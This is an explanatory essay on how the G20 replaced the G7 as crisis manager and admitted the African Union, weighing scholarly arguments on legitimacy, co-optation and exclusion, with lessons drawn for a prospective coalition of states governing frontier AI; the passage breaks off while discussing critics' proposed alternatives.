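# Did Widening the G7 into the G20 and Admitting the African Union Make Their Decisions More Accepted? Lessons for an AI Coalition

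## How the G20 replaced the G7 as crisis manager and how the African Union got a seat

The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders have met since the mid-1970s. For about three decades the big economies used it to coordinate their response to economic trouble. In November 2008, during a banking crisis, the leaders of the G20 took over that job. The G20 is a larger informal group, then made up of the European Union and 19 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. In 2023 it gave a permanent seat to the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states.

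Replacing the G7 with the G20 as crisis manager and giving the African Union a seat both increased developing countries' representation. It is less clear whether these steps made developing countries more willing to accept the group's decisions. The answer matters to governments considering an AI coalition, meaning a group of states that jointly develops frontier AI, controls access to it or sets rules for it, and chooses its own members. A coalition of a few rich states would face the same choice the G7 faced about whether to include developing countries.

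### The finance ministers' G20

The G20 came out of an earlier financial crisis, which broke out in Thailand in mid-1997 and spread over the next two years to Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Latin America. The G7's finance ministers found it hard to manage among themselves, partly because their countries' weight in the world economy had shrunk. The countries that would join them in the G20 held 14 per cent of the world's foreign reserves in 1991 and 43 per cent by 2006, according to *The Group of Twenty* (2007), a history that a study group of G20 members compiled partly from interviews with the founders.

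The United States first convened larger meetings, of 22 countries in 1998 and 33 in early 1999, but rich and emerging economies alike disliked how ad hoc they were. Another proposal was to upgrade the Interim Committee of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) into a decision-making body. Every IMF member had a voice in the committee, either directly or through another country. Sceptics objected that its meetings were large and formulaic and that some important emerging economies would have no direct seat. The G7 therefore had the option in 1999 of a body that represented every IMF member, but it preferred a small one whose members it could pick.

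On 25 September 1999 the G7 finance ministers announced the G20 and named Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, as its first chair. Department of Finance Canada's *Finance Minister Paul Martin Chosen as Inaugural Chairperson* (1999) described the aim as broader participation by countries "whose size or strategic importance" gave them a crucial role in the world economy. Its finance ministers and central bank governors first met in Berlin that December.

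The G7 called such countries "systemically significant". In *Systemically Significant States*, the political scientist Lora Anne Viola (2020) traced the phrase through G7 documents and found that the G7 coined it in 1999. It adapted "systemic risk", the danger that one failure sets off others across a financial system. The G7 never defined or measured systemic significance, and *The Group of Twenty* confirms that no written criteria existed. Officials wanted countries that mattered to the world economy and could contribute to its stability. They also wanted some regional balance and a group small enough for frank talk. They liked the name "G20" because a round number suggested that the list was closed, whereas "G19" might have encouraged more applicants.

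Three accounts differ on who chose the G20's members, but all of them name officials from G7 countries. Viola, following the summit scholar John Kirton, writes that Martin and the US Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, chose them by intuition. According to the G20's own history, the G7's deputy finance ministers drew up the list. The political economist Robert Wade writes that two deputies, one American and one German, went down a list of countries saying "in" or "out".

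The choice of members is hard to explain by any consistent test. Thailand, where the crisis began, got no seat, and neither did Spain, Switzerland or Nigeria. Indonesia seems to have been added late. Its political instability had worried the G7, and it was not on a list of 18 countries that the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto published on 30 November 1999.

The G7's deputies discussed several African candidates but invited only South Africa. They judged that no other candidate mattered enough both globally and in its region. They also expected the group to deal with financial stability rather than development, which makes the choice understandable. But the G20 was soon discussing aid and poverty too, with one African member for a continent of more than fifty states. South Africa's neighbours had not chosen it to represent them, but its finance minister, Trevor Manuel, said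 in 2000 that countries like his were "influential, although not powerful" and needed to engage on behalf of their neighbours too.

### Washington and Pittsburgh

For nine years the G20 remained a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers, while leaders met as the G8 (the G7 plus Russia). At its 2007 summit in Heiligendamm, the G8 began a regular dialogue with Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa, according to Hugo Dobson's *The G20 and its position within global governance* (2024). The five countries did not become members.

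When the financial crisis struck in 2008, President George W. Bush had to decide which countries to invite to a summit in Washington. As the summit ended on 15 November, he told reporters that this had been his first decision and that he had wanted "the G20 nations, as opposed to the G8 or the G13" (the G8 plus the five), according to the White House's *President Bush Hosts Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008). His adviser Daniel Price had explained the choice three days earlier, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Daniel Price and David McCormick* (2008). Price said that some had proposed a smaller meeting, but Bush wanted a broader mix of developed and developing countries from several regions. G20 officials also had existing channels they could use to prepare a summit and continue the work afterwards. By Price's figure, G20 members produced almost 90 per cent of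 world output.

Existing channels probably mattered a lot, because Bush had about three weeks to prepare and a ready-made list spared him a fight over invitations. Using that list also meant that the countries whose leaders would manage the largest economic crisis in decades were ones picked by intuition in 1999 for meetings of finance ministers. Spain's prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, lobbied one government after another for a place and finally got the second of France's two seats. France had two because it also held the EU presidency that half-year.

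Other leaders had their reasons for wanting or fearing the wider format. Gordon Brown of Britain and Kevin Rudd of Australia lobbied Bush for it, and Rudd knew the likely alternative was an enlarged G8 without Australia. Brazil, which chaired the finance ministers' G20 that year, wanted leaders to take over so that the group could move faster. Nicolas Sarkozy of France pressed Bush for a summit but would have preferred a smaller group of leaders with shared values. Japan, Canada and Italy worried that a bigger group would weaken their position. China had always regarded the G7 as illegitimate but was also wary of the G20. Bush's proposal surprised China, which went along with it.

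Most of these reasons concern who had to be present for a rescue to work, or who stood to gain or lose a place. Few concern how the meeting would look to the more than 170 uninvited governments. In 2009, Andrew Cooper wrote that the G8 was weak in both legitimacy and efficiency. The legitimacy problem was old and well known, but leaders acted when the crisis made the efficiency problem acute.

The leaders agreed a large rescue package at their second summit, in London in April 2009. They met again in Pittsburgh that September and designated the G20 "the premier forum for our international economic cooperation". Reuters' *Analyst view G20 ends reign of G7 in Pittsburgh* (2009) treated this as the end of the G7's long reign over the world economy. The leaders argued in the G20's *Pittsburgh summit declaration* that "critical players" had to be at the table. The G20 itself has no votes to redistribute,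 but the leaders committed themselves to shifting at least 5 per cent of IMF quotas, which largely determine votes in the Fund, towards under-represented countries. They also backed an increase of at least 3 per cent in the voting power of developing and transition countries at the World Bank.

The G20's own members named it the premier forum, and the G7 did not dissolve. Just after the Pittsburgh summit, Japan's prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, said that the G8 should stay because leaders with similar values could talk more candidly there. G7 countries hosted the first four G20 summits. South Korea, which hosted the fifth in Seoul in November 2010, was the first country outside the G7 to have the host's power over a summit agenda. Viola argues that the G7 has, if anything, grown stronger since. It is therefore fair to say that the G20 replaced the G7 in managing economic crises, but "replaced"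 is too strong for most of the G7's other work.

### The African Union's seat

South Africa remained the only African member for 24 years. *Symbolism to Transformation*, a paper from the Africa Policy Research Institute (APRI), a think tank, found that no significant initiative came out of Africa's relationship with the G20 between 1999 and 2023. That is harsh, because the G20 had by then launched its Compact with Africa, a programme to attract private investment. But African governments could influence the agenda only through South Africa or as guests invited by the host.

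The AU lobbied for a seat for seven years, according to the Wilson Center's *Africa's Bargaining Chip to the G20*. The campaign became more visible from 2021, when the American economist Jeffrey Sachs called for a "G21". *Why the G20 Needs the AU* (2023), by the consultancy Development Reimagined, records that Presidents Macky Sall of Senegal and Nana Akufo-Addo of Ghana repeatedly took up the cause in 2022. The finance ministers of Egypt, Senegal and Ghana wrote to the G20 asking for more African engagement and a revival of its debt suspension scheme, according to the newsletter Africa Confidential. AU officials had a precedent in the European Union, a regional body that already had its own seat.

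Support from the members built up over about a year:

- In November 2022, around the Bali summit, France, China and the EU backed the AU's admission. India, which was about to take over as host, had no formal position, as Africa Confidential's *African Union wins backing for G20 seat* noted at the time.
- In December 2022 President Joe Biden endorsed a permanent seat at a summit with African leaders in Washington, saying it had "been a long time in coming", in words that Devex later quoted.
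- In June 2023 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked his G20 counterparts to admit the AU.
- By August 2023 Japan and Germany had joined the United States, China and France in endorsing full membership, as Mayaki and Sembene (2023), in *The African Union should prepare now for G-20 membership*, reported.

Even so, three days before the New Delhi summit, a spokeswoman for the AU Commission said it had received no invitation, according to Africanews' *AU has not yet received invitation to g20 says spokeswoman* (2023). On 9 September, Modi greeted the AU's chair, President Azali Assoumani of Comoros, with a hug, according to AP's *The African Union is joining the G20*. The G20 leaders welcomed the AU as a permanent member in their New Delhi declaration the same day.

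They did not name any criteria that the AU had met. Sall had argued from Africa's economic and demographic weight, and the Wilson Center article points to the AU's common front during the COVID-19 pandemic and its continental free trade area, both of which suggested that 55 states could act together. UN News' *UN welcomes G20 leaders’ declaration in New Delhi* (2023) quotes the UN secretary-general's spokesman calling the decision "a reflection of Africa's growing influence". Washington and Beijing also had little to lose by supporting the AU, because no member had to give up a seat and the group has no votes to dilute. India, which took up the cause late, gained standing as a spokesman for poorer countries.

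Devex described the AU's new status as the same as the EU's. The EU attends the meetings but, as Dobson points out, never holds the presidency. If the AU's status is exactly the same, it can debate every text but cannot hold the one-year presidency.

### How the group reaches and carries out decisions

The presidency matters because the host sets the agenda and supplies the staff, and little else in the G20 is fixed. The group has no charter or permanent secretariat, and its decisions are not legally binding. Members decide by consensus rather than by vote, so any one of them can block a joint communiqué. If they cannot agree, the host can issue a chair's statement in its own name. The presidency moves to a new country each year, rotating among five groups of members, and the previous, current and next hosts work together as a "troika" to provide continuity.

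Officials do most of the G20's work before the leaders arrive. On the finance track, finance ministries and central banks negotiate over the economy, debt and banking rules. On the sherpa track, the officials who represent leaders in negotiations before a summit, called sherpas, cover subjects such as trade, employment, agriculture and development. Keith Hennessey, an economic adviser to Bush, recalled that each country had four people in the 2008 discussions: the leader, the finance minister, the sherpa and the deputy finance minister. If a member lacks staff for the year of preparation, most of the text will be settled before its leader can influence it.

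Hosts also choose the guests, who may not be invited again. Spain is now a permanent guest, but South Korea dropped the Netherlands in 2010 after it had attended the first four summits. Saudi Arabia invited Switzerland in 2020, but the next two hosts did not. In 2009 states outside the G20, with Singapore in a central role, formed the Global Governance Group, which has grown to about thirty members. They asked the G20 to consult non-members rather than rejecting it, and insisted that only the United Nations had universal membership and unquestioned legitimacy.

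The G20 has no staff of its own, so it relies on other bodies to carry out its decisions. At Pittsburgh, the leaders asked the IMF to analyse whether members' economic policies fitted together, and asked the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial authorities, to monitor new standards on bankers' pay. In New Delhi, they pressed the Inclusive Framework, in which more than 140 jurisdictions negotiate tax rules under the OECD (a club of mostly rich states), to settle the last points of a tax treaty. Countries outside the G20 therefore usually encounter G20 decisions as IMF programmes, banking standards or draft tax treaties, and evidence of acceptance has to come from how they react to those.

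### Legitimacy, acceptance and outcome shift

*Legitimacy* here means the belief, among those a body affects, that it has the right to decide. Whether the body deserves that belief is a moral question, which philosophers call normative legitimacy. The belief can rest on who takes part in a decision (input legitimacy) or on what the decision achieves (output legitimacy). Before the New Delhi summit, Elizabeth Sidiropoulos argued that the AU's full participation would increase the G20's legitimacy. Her argument relied largely on input, since membership would give an underrepresented continent a voice. Her prediction was plausible, but it concerned what people would believe rather than what governments would do.

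*Acceptance* is what governments do about a decision. A state may endorse it, carry it out, ignore it, or take the matter to another body. Acceptance can easily exist without legitimacy, and vice versa. For example, a small state's banks may depend on accounts with large banks abroad. The G20's leaders call for every country to apply the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, and this state has a seat in neither body. Its government may think that the G20 has no right to tell it what to do, but it still passes a law applying the standards because the foreign banks might otherwise close the accounts. Anyone who counted only laws passed would record acceptance and might wrongly infer legitimacy. The opposite error is also possible, since a government can think a rule legitimate but lack the money or officials to apply it.

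An *outcome shift* is a change in what the group decided, funded or carried out that would not have happened without the new members. A new member's speech does not count, nor does a paragraph the old members would have written anyway. *Co-optation* means giving a critic a seat to win its support without giving it power over decisions. Viola comes close to alleging co-optation when she writes that the G20 serves to "assuage newly relevant states" while preventing a real shift of authority. Her evidence is the G7's choice of words and its continued separate meetings. This is good evidence of how the founders saw the newcomers, but weaker evidence of whether the newcomers later changed any decision.

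### Why the two cases are hard to read

To study the effects of widening, a researcher would ideally compare many groups, some that widened and some that did not. The G20 offers only two episodes, and they involved different kinds of change. In 2008, its existing members took over crisis management from the smaller G7, and no new members joined. In 2023, the African Union joined, and the G20's task stayed the same. If the two episodes had different effects, the reason could be the kind of change rather than who the newcomers were.

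The crisis and the wider format also arrived together in 2008, which makes their effects hard to separate. Frightened governments cooperate more readily, and a government that needs an IMF loan cannot easily dispute who designed the terms, so states might have accepted a rescue led by the G7 as well. But the crisis started in the United States and damaged the standing of the countries that used to give economic advice, which would have made a rescue led by the G7 harder to accept. It is impossible to know which effect would have been stronger, because the G7 did not lead the 2008 rescue alone.

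The seats may also be a result of influence rather than its cause. Emerging economies were admitted because they had already grown rich enough to matter, and the UN spokesman said the AU's seat reflected influence that Africa already had. Any gains that followed might have come from that wealth or influence even without a seat.

The AU joined in the middle of four years in which developing countries set the G20's agenda, with Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa holding the presidency in turn from 2022 to 2025. A G20 text from 2024 or 2025 that favours Africa could therefore owe more to the host than to the new member. The best way to tell is to trace individual decisions and establish who proposed them, whether they were already under way before the widening, and who carried them out. Regions that still have no seat, such as the Caribbean and the Pacific islands, offer a rough comparison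 with Africa after 2023, though they differ from it in size, debt and how actively the great powers seek their support.

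## The case that wider membership won wider acceptance

Supporters of the G20 usually defend it by comparing it with narrower groups. After the New Delhi summit, Jim O'Neill (2023), the economist who coined the term BRIC for Brazil, Russia, India and China, called the G20 the only body with the scope and legitimacy to offer global solutions. He thought it made the G7 look like a sideshow, along with BRICS, the group those four countries later formed with South Africa.

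Macky Sall, then chair of the AU, gave the clearest account of why membership should change how governments behave. In *A seat for Africa at the G-20*, Sall (2022) wrote that Africa had to absorb decisions made by others, even on matters that affected it directly, and that this could weaken the G20's credibility. If the AU had a seat, African countries "would have ownership of G-20 decisions", and he expected the G20's policies to be carried out more fully as a result. His prediction concerns acceptance as well as belief, so the later conduct of African governments can provide evidence for or against it.

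### Four kinds of legitimacy

Kirton (2019), in *The G20's Growing Legitimacy*, makes a fuller scholarly case. He directs the G20 Research Group in Toronto, and he argues that the G20 had substantial legitimacy from the start and gained more over time. The political scientist Robert Keohane had defined legitimacy as "the right to rule", which puts the emphasis on who takes part. Kirton prefers the "rightness of the rule", which is closer to normative legitimacy than to what outsiders believe. He distinguishes four kinds:

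- Inherent or constitutional legitimacy comes from a group's founding purpose and make-up. Kirton argues that the founders picked countries with enough weight and enough connections to damage the world economy or to help rescue it. They also gave the G20 two missions, financial stability and a globalisation that benefits everyone. He counts how often summit documents affirm each mission, and the second has outnumbered the first since 2013.
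- Input legitimacy comes from who takes part. Membership stayed the same from 2008 to 2019, but hosts invited more guests, including small countries and the chairs of regional organisations. Every member's leader attended the first three summits, and 90 to 95 per cent attended the later ones. No member left, and outsiders such as the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries argued for admission.
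- Throughput legitimacy comes from how members deal with one another on the way to a decision. Kirton's main evidence is that hosting came to rotate between G7 countries and others, while hosts gained more freedom to set the agenda.
- Output legitimacy comes from results. Kirton credits the G20 with stopping the 2008 crisis and with keeping the later European one from spreading. He also reports that members' compliance with the commitments his group assessed averaged 71 per cent.

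The hosting record is probably his best evidence, because the host has real power over the agenda. The first four summits were in G7 countries, but countries outside the G7 hosted seven of the next ten. The rotation was slow to reach Africa, though. Kirton (2025) points out in *Prospects for the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* that Johannesburg, in November 2025, was the twentieth regular summit and the first in an African country.

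Equal time to speak is weaker evidence. Kirton recounts that Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, spoke longest at the 2008 Washington summit. The other leaders heard her out, but she persuaded few of them. Kirton treats this as progress towards a meeting in which everyone has an equal voice and the best argument prevails. A sceptic could say that she had a voice but no influence. Kirton concedes that a firm verdict would require knowing what leaders and sherpas said in private.

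Kirton's figures also support "high" better than "growing". Attendance started out perfect and then fell slightly. He describes compliance as rising from 57 per cent for the 2009 London summit to 79 per cent for the 2018 Buenos Aires summit. But his table gives 75 per cent for the 2008 Washington summit, so most of the rise comes from starting the count in London. These scores also cover only members' compliance with their own promises, so they leave out the countries that had no part in making them.

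Requests to join are harder to interpret than Kirton allows. He writes that they show outsiders regard the G20 as legitimate, "or would be if they were admitted". That qualification weakens his claim, since a government may want a seat precisely because it objects to others deciding without it. The AU, for example, applied to join in 2022, as World Politics Review's *African Leaders Push for More Seats at the G-20 Table* reported. Sall told an economic forum in France that a seat would undo an "injustice", according to eNCA's *Senegal leader backs permanent African Union seat at G20*. The application shows that the G20 mattered to the AU and that it wanted to get in, but not that it already accepted the group's right to decide.

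Kirton complains that most critics stress membership "without offering any evidence" that more members would make the group more legitimate. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to defenders of widening. The G20's membership stayed fixed throughout the summits he studied, so new members cannot explain any trend in his figures. He does not apply the same measures to the G7, the obvious comparison. He also recommends more ministerial meetings because more people could take part, and so assumes the link between numbers and legitimacy that he wants the critics to prove.

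Kirton could reply that his case depends more on which countries are members than on how many. A group would then gain legitimacy by admitting the countries its work requires, and further members would add little. But he would need a standard for deciding which countries those are. He calls the founders' criteria clear, although they never wrote any down.

### Did the G20 have the right members?

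Jasper Blom, a political economist at the University of Sheffield, calls a group's membership "rightful" if it includes the relevant actors (*G-group legitimacy in global governance*, *Third World Quarterly*, 2022). He argues that who is relevant depends on what the group does. From earlier research he takes three roles for the G7 and G20: accommodating rising powers, which might otherwise challenge the existing order; dealing with risks that spread through a connected financial system; and steering technical bodies such as the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision.

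Blom then chose measures for each role and followed them from 1985 to 2019. To see whether the groups contained the main economic powers, he used output, trade, foreign direct investment and currency reserves. For the financial role he used bank assets, stock markets, international finance and currency trading. For the steering role he counted seats or votes in four technical bodies. Some of his results show how far the G7 had shrunk:

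| Share held by members | G7, earlier | G7, later | G20, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 67% (1986) | 45% (2019) | about 78% |
| World bank assets | 83% (1986) | 39% (2019) | over 80% |
| National seats on the Financial Stability Board or its predecessor | 81% (before 2009) | about a third | 86% |

Blom concludes that the move to the G20 was necessary to keep the membership legitimate as the G7's share of the world economy fell. The emerging members offset the G7's decline in output and trade and more than offset it in reserves, but they offset only part of it in most areas of finance. He infers that the need to accommodate rising powers drove the change more than financial risk did.

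The evidence is less clear-cut for individual countries. The members chosen in 1999 were not exactly the world's largest economies on any of Blom's measures. Argentina and South Africa fell outside the top twenty on several, while financial centres such as Switzerland, the Netherlands and Hong Kong had a good claim to membership on financial grounds. But no excluded country consistently outranked the members, so Blom's evidence supports the modest defence that none had an obviously better claim to a place.

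Blom's result for the steering role should carry less weight. For the G20's first ten years, the G7 dominated the Financial Stability Board's predecessor, and most emerging members had no seat on the Basel Committee. They got their seats in 2009, after the G20's leaders called for reform of these bodies. As Blom acknowledges, the technical bodies changed to fit the G20, so the members' strong position in them cannot explain why these countries belonged in the G20. The change does show that a place in one group can lead to places in others.

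### Why the numbers may not persuade outsiders

A membership can pass Blom's test while people outside still reject it. Suppose a small island state produces 0.01 per cent of world output. Admitting it would leave the G20's share at about 78 per cent, as would admitting almost any other excluded country on its own. None of these countries will therefore be a strong candidate under a test based on economic size, however many of them there are. The island's government may still have to apply banking standards that the G20 endorsed. If it complains that it had no say, pointing out that its economy is small does not answer the complaint.

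Blom's survey of earlier research suggests that elites in the rising powers that joined the G20 view its legitimacy positively, while non-members consider its membership insufficiently legitimate. Non-members form groups, such as the Global Governance Group, and argue from their combined weight, rarely claiming a seat on the strength of their own economies. The 2008 expansion therefore seems to have won acceptance mainly among the countries it admitted.

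The G20's defenders still consider that a substantial success, because a rescue in 2008 needed the large emerging economies much more than it needed small states. The emerging economies also cared how they were treated. They had been guests at the G8, which decided what subjects to discuss with them. Before the first G20 summit, Brazil's finance minister, Guido Mantega, said his delegation would not attend as "mere coffee drinkers". *The New G20 Politics of Global Economic Governance* (Luckhurst, 2020) cites his remark along with similar ones from Chinese and Indian policymakers.

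### The arguments for the African Union's seat

African leaders could also argue from size, but only by adding together the economies of the AU's 55 members. Sall pointed out that Africa's countries combined would be the world's eighth-largest economy. The philosopher Thomas Pogge recalls that much the same fact had once counted against the AU, because all its members together produced no more than the United Kingdom.

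The European Union already had a seat. In *The Case for a G21*, Sachs called its inclusion a "masterstroke" because the European Commission could credibly speak for 27 countries on economic policy. Twenty leaders thus represented 43 states with about 63 per cent of the world's people. By Sall's calculation, adding the African Union would bring in the views of 54 more countries and raise that share to about 80 per cent.

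The AU's single seat adds a lot of representation, provided that its holder can speak for the whole AU. Dersso and Mehari (2023) argue in *Why African Union's membership in the G20 matters* that the seat will benefit all AU members only if its holder presents positions that the members have negotiated and adopted in common.

Modi rejected economic size as the test of whose voice should count. When an interviewer mentioned that the G20 produces 85 per cent of world output, he replied that "every voice matters" whatever a country's GDP (narendramodi.in, *PM Modi's interview to PTI*, 2023). In August he had told a South African newspaper that the global order needed to hear those most affected by G20 decisions, and that Africa "should be given its due" (Mail & Guardian, *AU will be part of G20 during my presidency, says Narendra Modi*, 2023). In June an official source had described the proposal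 to give the African Union full membership as a step towards a "just, fair, more inclusive and representative" world order (Al Arabiya English, *India's Modi seeks African Union's full membership in G20*, 2023).

Modi's principle addresses the island state's complaint in a way that Blom's measures cannot. But G20 decisions affect nearly everyone, so the principle gives no reason to stop at the AU. The leaders did not adopt it in New Delhi. They argued from expected results instead, writing in their declaration that the AU's inclusion would "significantly contribute to addressing the global challenges of our time" (quoted in African Business' *African Union and presidents welcome G20 membership*, 2023). That argument does not commit the members to any position on who else deserves a seat.

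African leaders welcomed the decision mostly as a gain in influence. In statements that allAfrica (2023) collected, AU Commission chair Moussa Faki Mahamat expected the seat to help in "amplifying advocacy" for the continent. Kenya's president, William Ruto, expected more voice and visibility, and linked the seat to reform of the international financial institutions. Neither man said that African governments should now give the G20's decisions more respect.

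Two days after the G20 admitted the African Union, Dersso and Mehari wrote that the G20 had "enormously expanded its legitimacy" and that Africa had until then been a "receiver rather than shaper" of its decisions. Their main example is the Common Framework, the G20's 2020 procedure for restructuring poor countries' debts. They call it slow and ambiguous, partly because Africa lacked representation. Development Reimagined gives an example from 2009, when a committee of ten African finance ministers and central bank governors sent the G20 a list of demands that included easier access to IMF money and more votes in the financial institutions. Most of the demands were still relevant 14 years later.

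Both examples show that African governments had good reason to complain. They are weaker evidence that a seat would have changed the result, since creditors could have bargained just as slowly with the AU present. Dersso and Mehari also point out that as the G20 took over economic decisions, it reduced the role of the United Nations, where Africa has the largest regional membership. In their view, the AU's seat makes up for only part of the influence Africa lost as a result.

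### How inclusion leads to demands for more inclusion

Luckhurst thinks that widening a group limits what its governments can refuse afterwards. In Luckhurst (2019), *The G20 Hub of Decentralizing Global Governance Authority*, he attributes the shift from the G7 to the G20 to the growth of China and India, which reduced the G7's advantage in resources, and a series of financial crises, which damaged its reputation for knowing how to run an economy. In the 2020 article, he argues that advocates of a broader agenda then tied the G20's legitimacy to inclusion. This caught the G7 governments in what he calls a "normative trap", because they could no longer easily ignore the priorities of developing members.

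His example is the 2010 Seoul summit, where South Korea put development on the agenda as the "Seoul Development Consensus", a label proposed by the charity Oxfam. The trap is a plausible mechanism that would give new members some influence even without votes. But Luckhurst's 2019 research drew partly on observing and talking with people in the G20's policy networks, and insiders may overrate how open the group is.

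Luckhurst also expects more demands from outside, because excluded groups may ask for a say when they see more kinds of participants getting one. Development Reimagined, by contrast, had assured G20 governments that admitting the AU would not "open the floodgates", because Africa and Europe are unusually integrated regions. Events so far give Luckhurst's view some support. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, Modi called the AU's admission significant and said that its spirit now had to extend beyond the G20 to all global institutions, according to the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025). But Sall was already asking for a stronger African voice on the UN Security Council before the AU had its G20 seat, so the admission cannot have created that demand.

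If Luckhurst is right, complaints about membership don't reliably show whether widening worked. A group that admitted newcomers on grounds of fairness may hear more such complaints than one that never claimed to be fair, even if more governments accept its decisions.

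## The case that widening added voices but left power where it was

Critics of the G20 make two distinct complaints. Some make the co-optation argument, that developing countries got seats but little influence because the G7 kept control of the agenda, the staff work and the institutions that carry out decisions. Others make the exclusion argument, that a group which chooses its own members has no authority over non-members, however well it treats its members. Brazil has a seat, so it can complain of co-optation but not of exclusion, while Norway has no seat and has mostly complained of exclusion.

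### Seats without control

*The G-20 and International Economic Governance* (Beeson and Bell, 2009), published just after the first leaders' summit, asked whether the G20 would allow real cooperation or become an instrument of "hegemonic incorporation", in which dominant states draw newcomers into an order they already run. It concluded that the United States and the G7 still dominated the system, but that the G20 gave other countries some scope to influence outcomes.

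Wade (2011), in *Emerging World Order?*, took up the term and made it easier to test. He distinguished three ways in which countries can take part in a widened group:

- In hegemonic incorporation, the larger group reaches agreements but the dominant states write them. Newcomers go along and look for national advantage within those limits.
- In multilateral cooperation, proposals come from across the membership and everyone is willing to compromise.
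- In "Westphalian assertion", named after the 1648 peace that scholars associate with state sovereignty, countries cooperate mainly to block one another's proposals.

Wade places the finance ministers' G20 close to incorporation for most of its history. The country chairing the group routinely sent its proposals and draft communiqué to Washington before showing them to anyone else. Canadian and Australian officials did much of the organising, and they repeatedly got working groups to endorse the formula "globalization works", by which they meant privatisation, open markets and stable budgets with a safety net for the poor. Officials from developing countries contributed little. The meetings were in English and followed diplomatic habits familiar to G7 officials but not to the newcomers.

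Wade saw this at a G20 meeting in Sydney, where he gave the only paper that criticised the case for globalisation. Australian officials jeered him. The developing countries' representatives said nothing, but several told him afterwards that they were glad he had made the argument. When he asked why they had kept quiet, they said in effect that open disagreement would be asking for trouble. This was one meeting in the early 2000s, and the account comes from the speaker who was jeered. Still, it is a warning that members of a consensus body may go along with a text they do not accept.

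The G7 also kept much of its control over money. At the London summit, G20 leaders promised to treble the IMF's resources, but Wade notes that the new funds were mostly credit lines from G7 states, which tied the Fund more closely to them. In 2010 Danny Bradlow, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, similarly told GlobalCapital that "the old G7 countries have not surrendered control of the agenda." In his view, the other members had gained the chance to join discussions and try to influence them.

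But Wade's own evidence suggests that by 2010 the United States and its allies no longer got their way in G20 discussions. China in particular blocked texts on exchange rates and trade imbalances, and several developing members influenced what the group said before the Copenhagen climate summit. In a leaked cable from January 2010, the senior American official for the G20 complained that Brazil, South Africa, India and China were "taking turns to impede US/EU initiatives". Wade reads this as the newcomers moving from being incorporated into the group towards asserting themselves within it. They could stop proposals, but they still rarely set the agenda.

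In *The G-20 Since the Global Financial Crisis*, Chodor (2017) argues that incorporating newcomers requires concessions, because they need a reason to go along. The crisis shifted economic power towards the South and discredited the American economic model there. According to Chodor, this made the United States less willing to offer concessions and the southern powers more confident, which led to gridlock. The co-optation argument therefore seems to fit the G20 considerably better before 2008 than afterwards. A government that can block a text has some power over what the group decides, even if it can't get its own proposals adopted.

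### Did the newcomers want more?

Some of the newcomers' passivity may have been a choice. The political scientist Miles Kahler argued in 2013 that Brazil, China and India were moderate reformers who wanted more influence in existing institutions and as many benefits as possible while giving up little of their freedom to make policy. The established powers responded with delay and co-optation, which preserved their influence and, in Kahler's view, made the institutions more legitimate.

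In *The G20 and Contested Global Governance*, Cooper (2014) found that the BRICS countries had made no sustained effort to influence the G20's design, while several middle powers used their turns as host more assertively. According to Wade, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were rich enough to count as high-income members of the World Bank but preferred to stay in the borrowers' category. Moving up would have meant paying in more capital and taking on more responsibility. Rich countries were happy to leave them there because it made the borrowers' share of votes look larger.

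If rising powers did not try to change the agenda, the fact that it stayed the same is weak evidence that the G7 kept them out. The officials in Sydney, however, held back because they feared the consequences. The informative cases are therefore those where newcomers openly pressed for something G7 governments opposed.

### Authority over the other 170 states

Several critics objected to the G20 on behalf of the countries outside it. Payne (2010), in *How many Gs are there in 'global governance' after the crisis?*, called them the "marginal majority" of the world's states. The economist Anders Åslund had made the objection in a November 2009 *Financial Times* article headed "The Group of 20 must be stopped". In *Debating the international legitimacy of the G20*, Steven Slaughter accepted that the group was important but considered its legitimacy "fundamentally uncertain" because states still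 disputed its membership and its relationship to older multilateral bodies.

The best-known attack on the G20 came from a rich country, Norway. Its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called the group "one of the greatest setbacks since World War II" in an interview shortly before the Toronto summit of June 2010 (Spiegel Online's *Norway Takes Aim at G-20*). He granted that it was more representative than the G7, but said that it had appointed itself and had no mandate. South Africa did not represent Africa there, he said, and Saudi Arabia did not represent the Arab world. He also worried that the group would settle in advance matters that belonged to bodies such as the World Health Organization. Council of Canadians' *‘The G20 lacks legitimacy’, says Norway’s foreign minister* quotes a newspaper article in which he predicted that the G20 would "quickly find itself stymied" if it in effect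 imposed its decisions on most other countries.

When the G20's leaders called for a shift of at least 3 percentage points in the World Bank's votes, the Bank's directors treated the figure as an instruction, according to Wade, although most of the Bank's member countries had no seat in the G20. This weakens a possible defence of the G20, which is that it imposes nothing. Barbara Matthews, a former US Treasury official, told GlobalCapital that the G20 was a political body meant to generate momentum and had never been intended to set rules.

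Non-members were also unimpressed by offers to speak for them. Wade reports that the IMF's managing director claimed to represent the developing countries outside the G20, but their officials did not find the claim credible. Indian officials sometimes argued in private that India, as the poorest member, represented the poorest countries, though those countries had not chosen it to do so.

Støre's objection rested partly on Norway's own claim to a seat. Asked whether he objected because Norway had no seat, he said no, but he then pointed out that the Nordic countries together formed the world's eighth- or ninth-largest economy and that Norway supplied a third of Germany's natural gas. Those facts are reasons to admit Norway or a Nordic group, but they do not show that a self-chosen club lacks authority.

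Fifteen years later Støre was prime minister, and Norway had just been a G20 guest two years running. In *The Prime Minister's contribution to the publication* (Norwegian Prime Minister's Office, 2025), he called the group "a cornerstone in global governance". He also thought the number of participants had perhaps grown too much. The guest seat may have co-opted him, softening a critic while the members gave up nothing. But he was writing for an anniversary volume, where politeness is normal, and by 2025 he may have worried more about losing international cooperation than about who led it. He still insisted that universal institutions had a "unique legitimacy" that the G20 should respect.

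### What the critics would put in its place

Støre preferred to reform the institutions that already had mandates, above all the United Nations, the IMF and the World Bank. This would give nearly every country some representation but do less about co-optation, since the United States alone can block the IMF's most important decisions.

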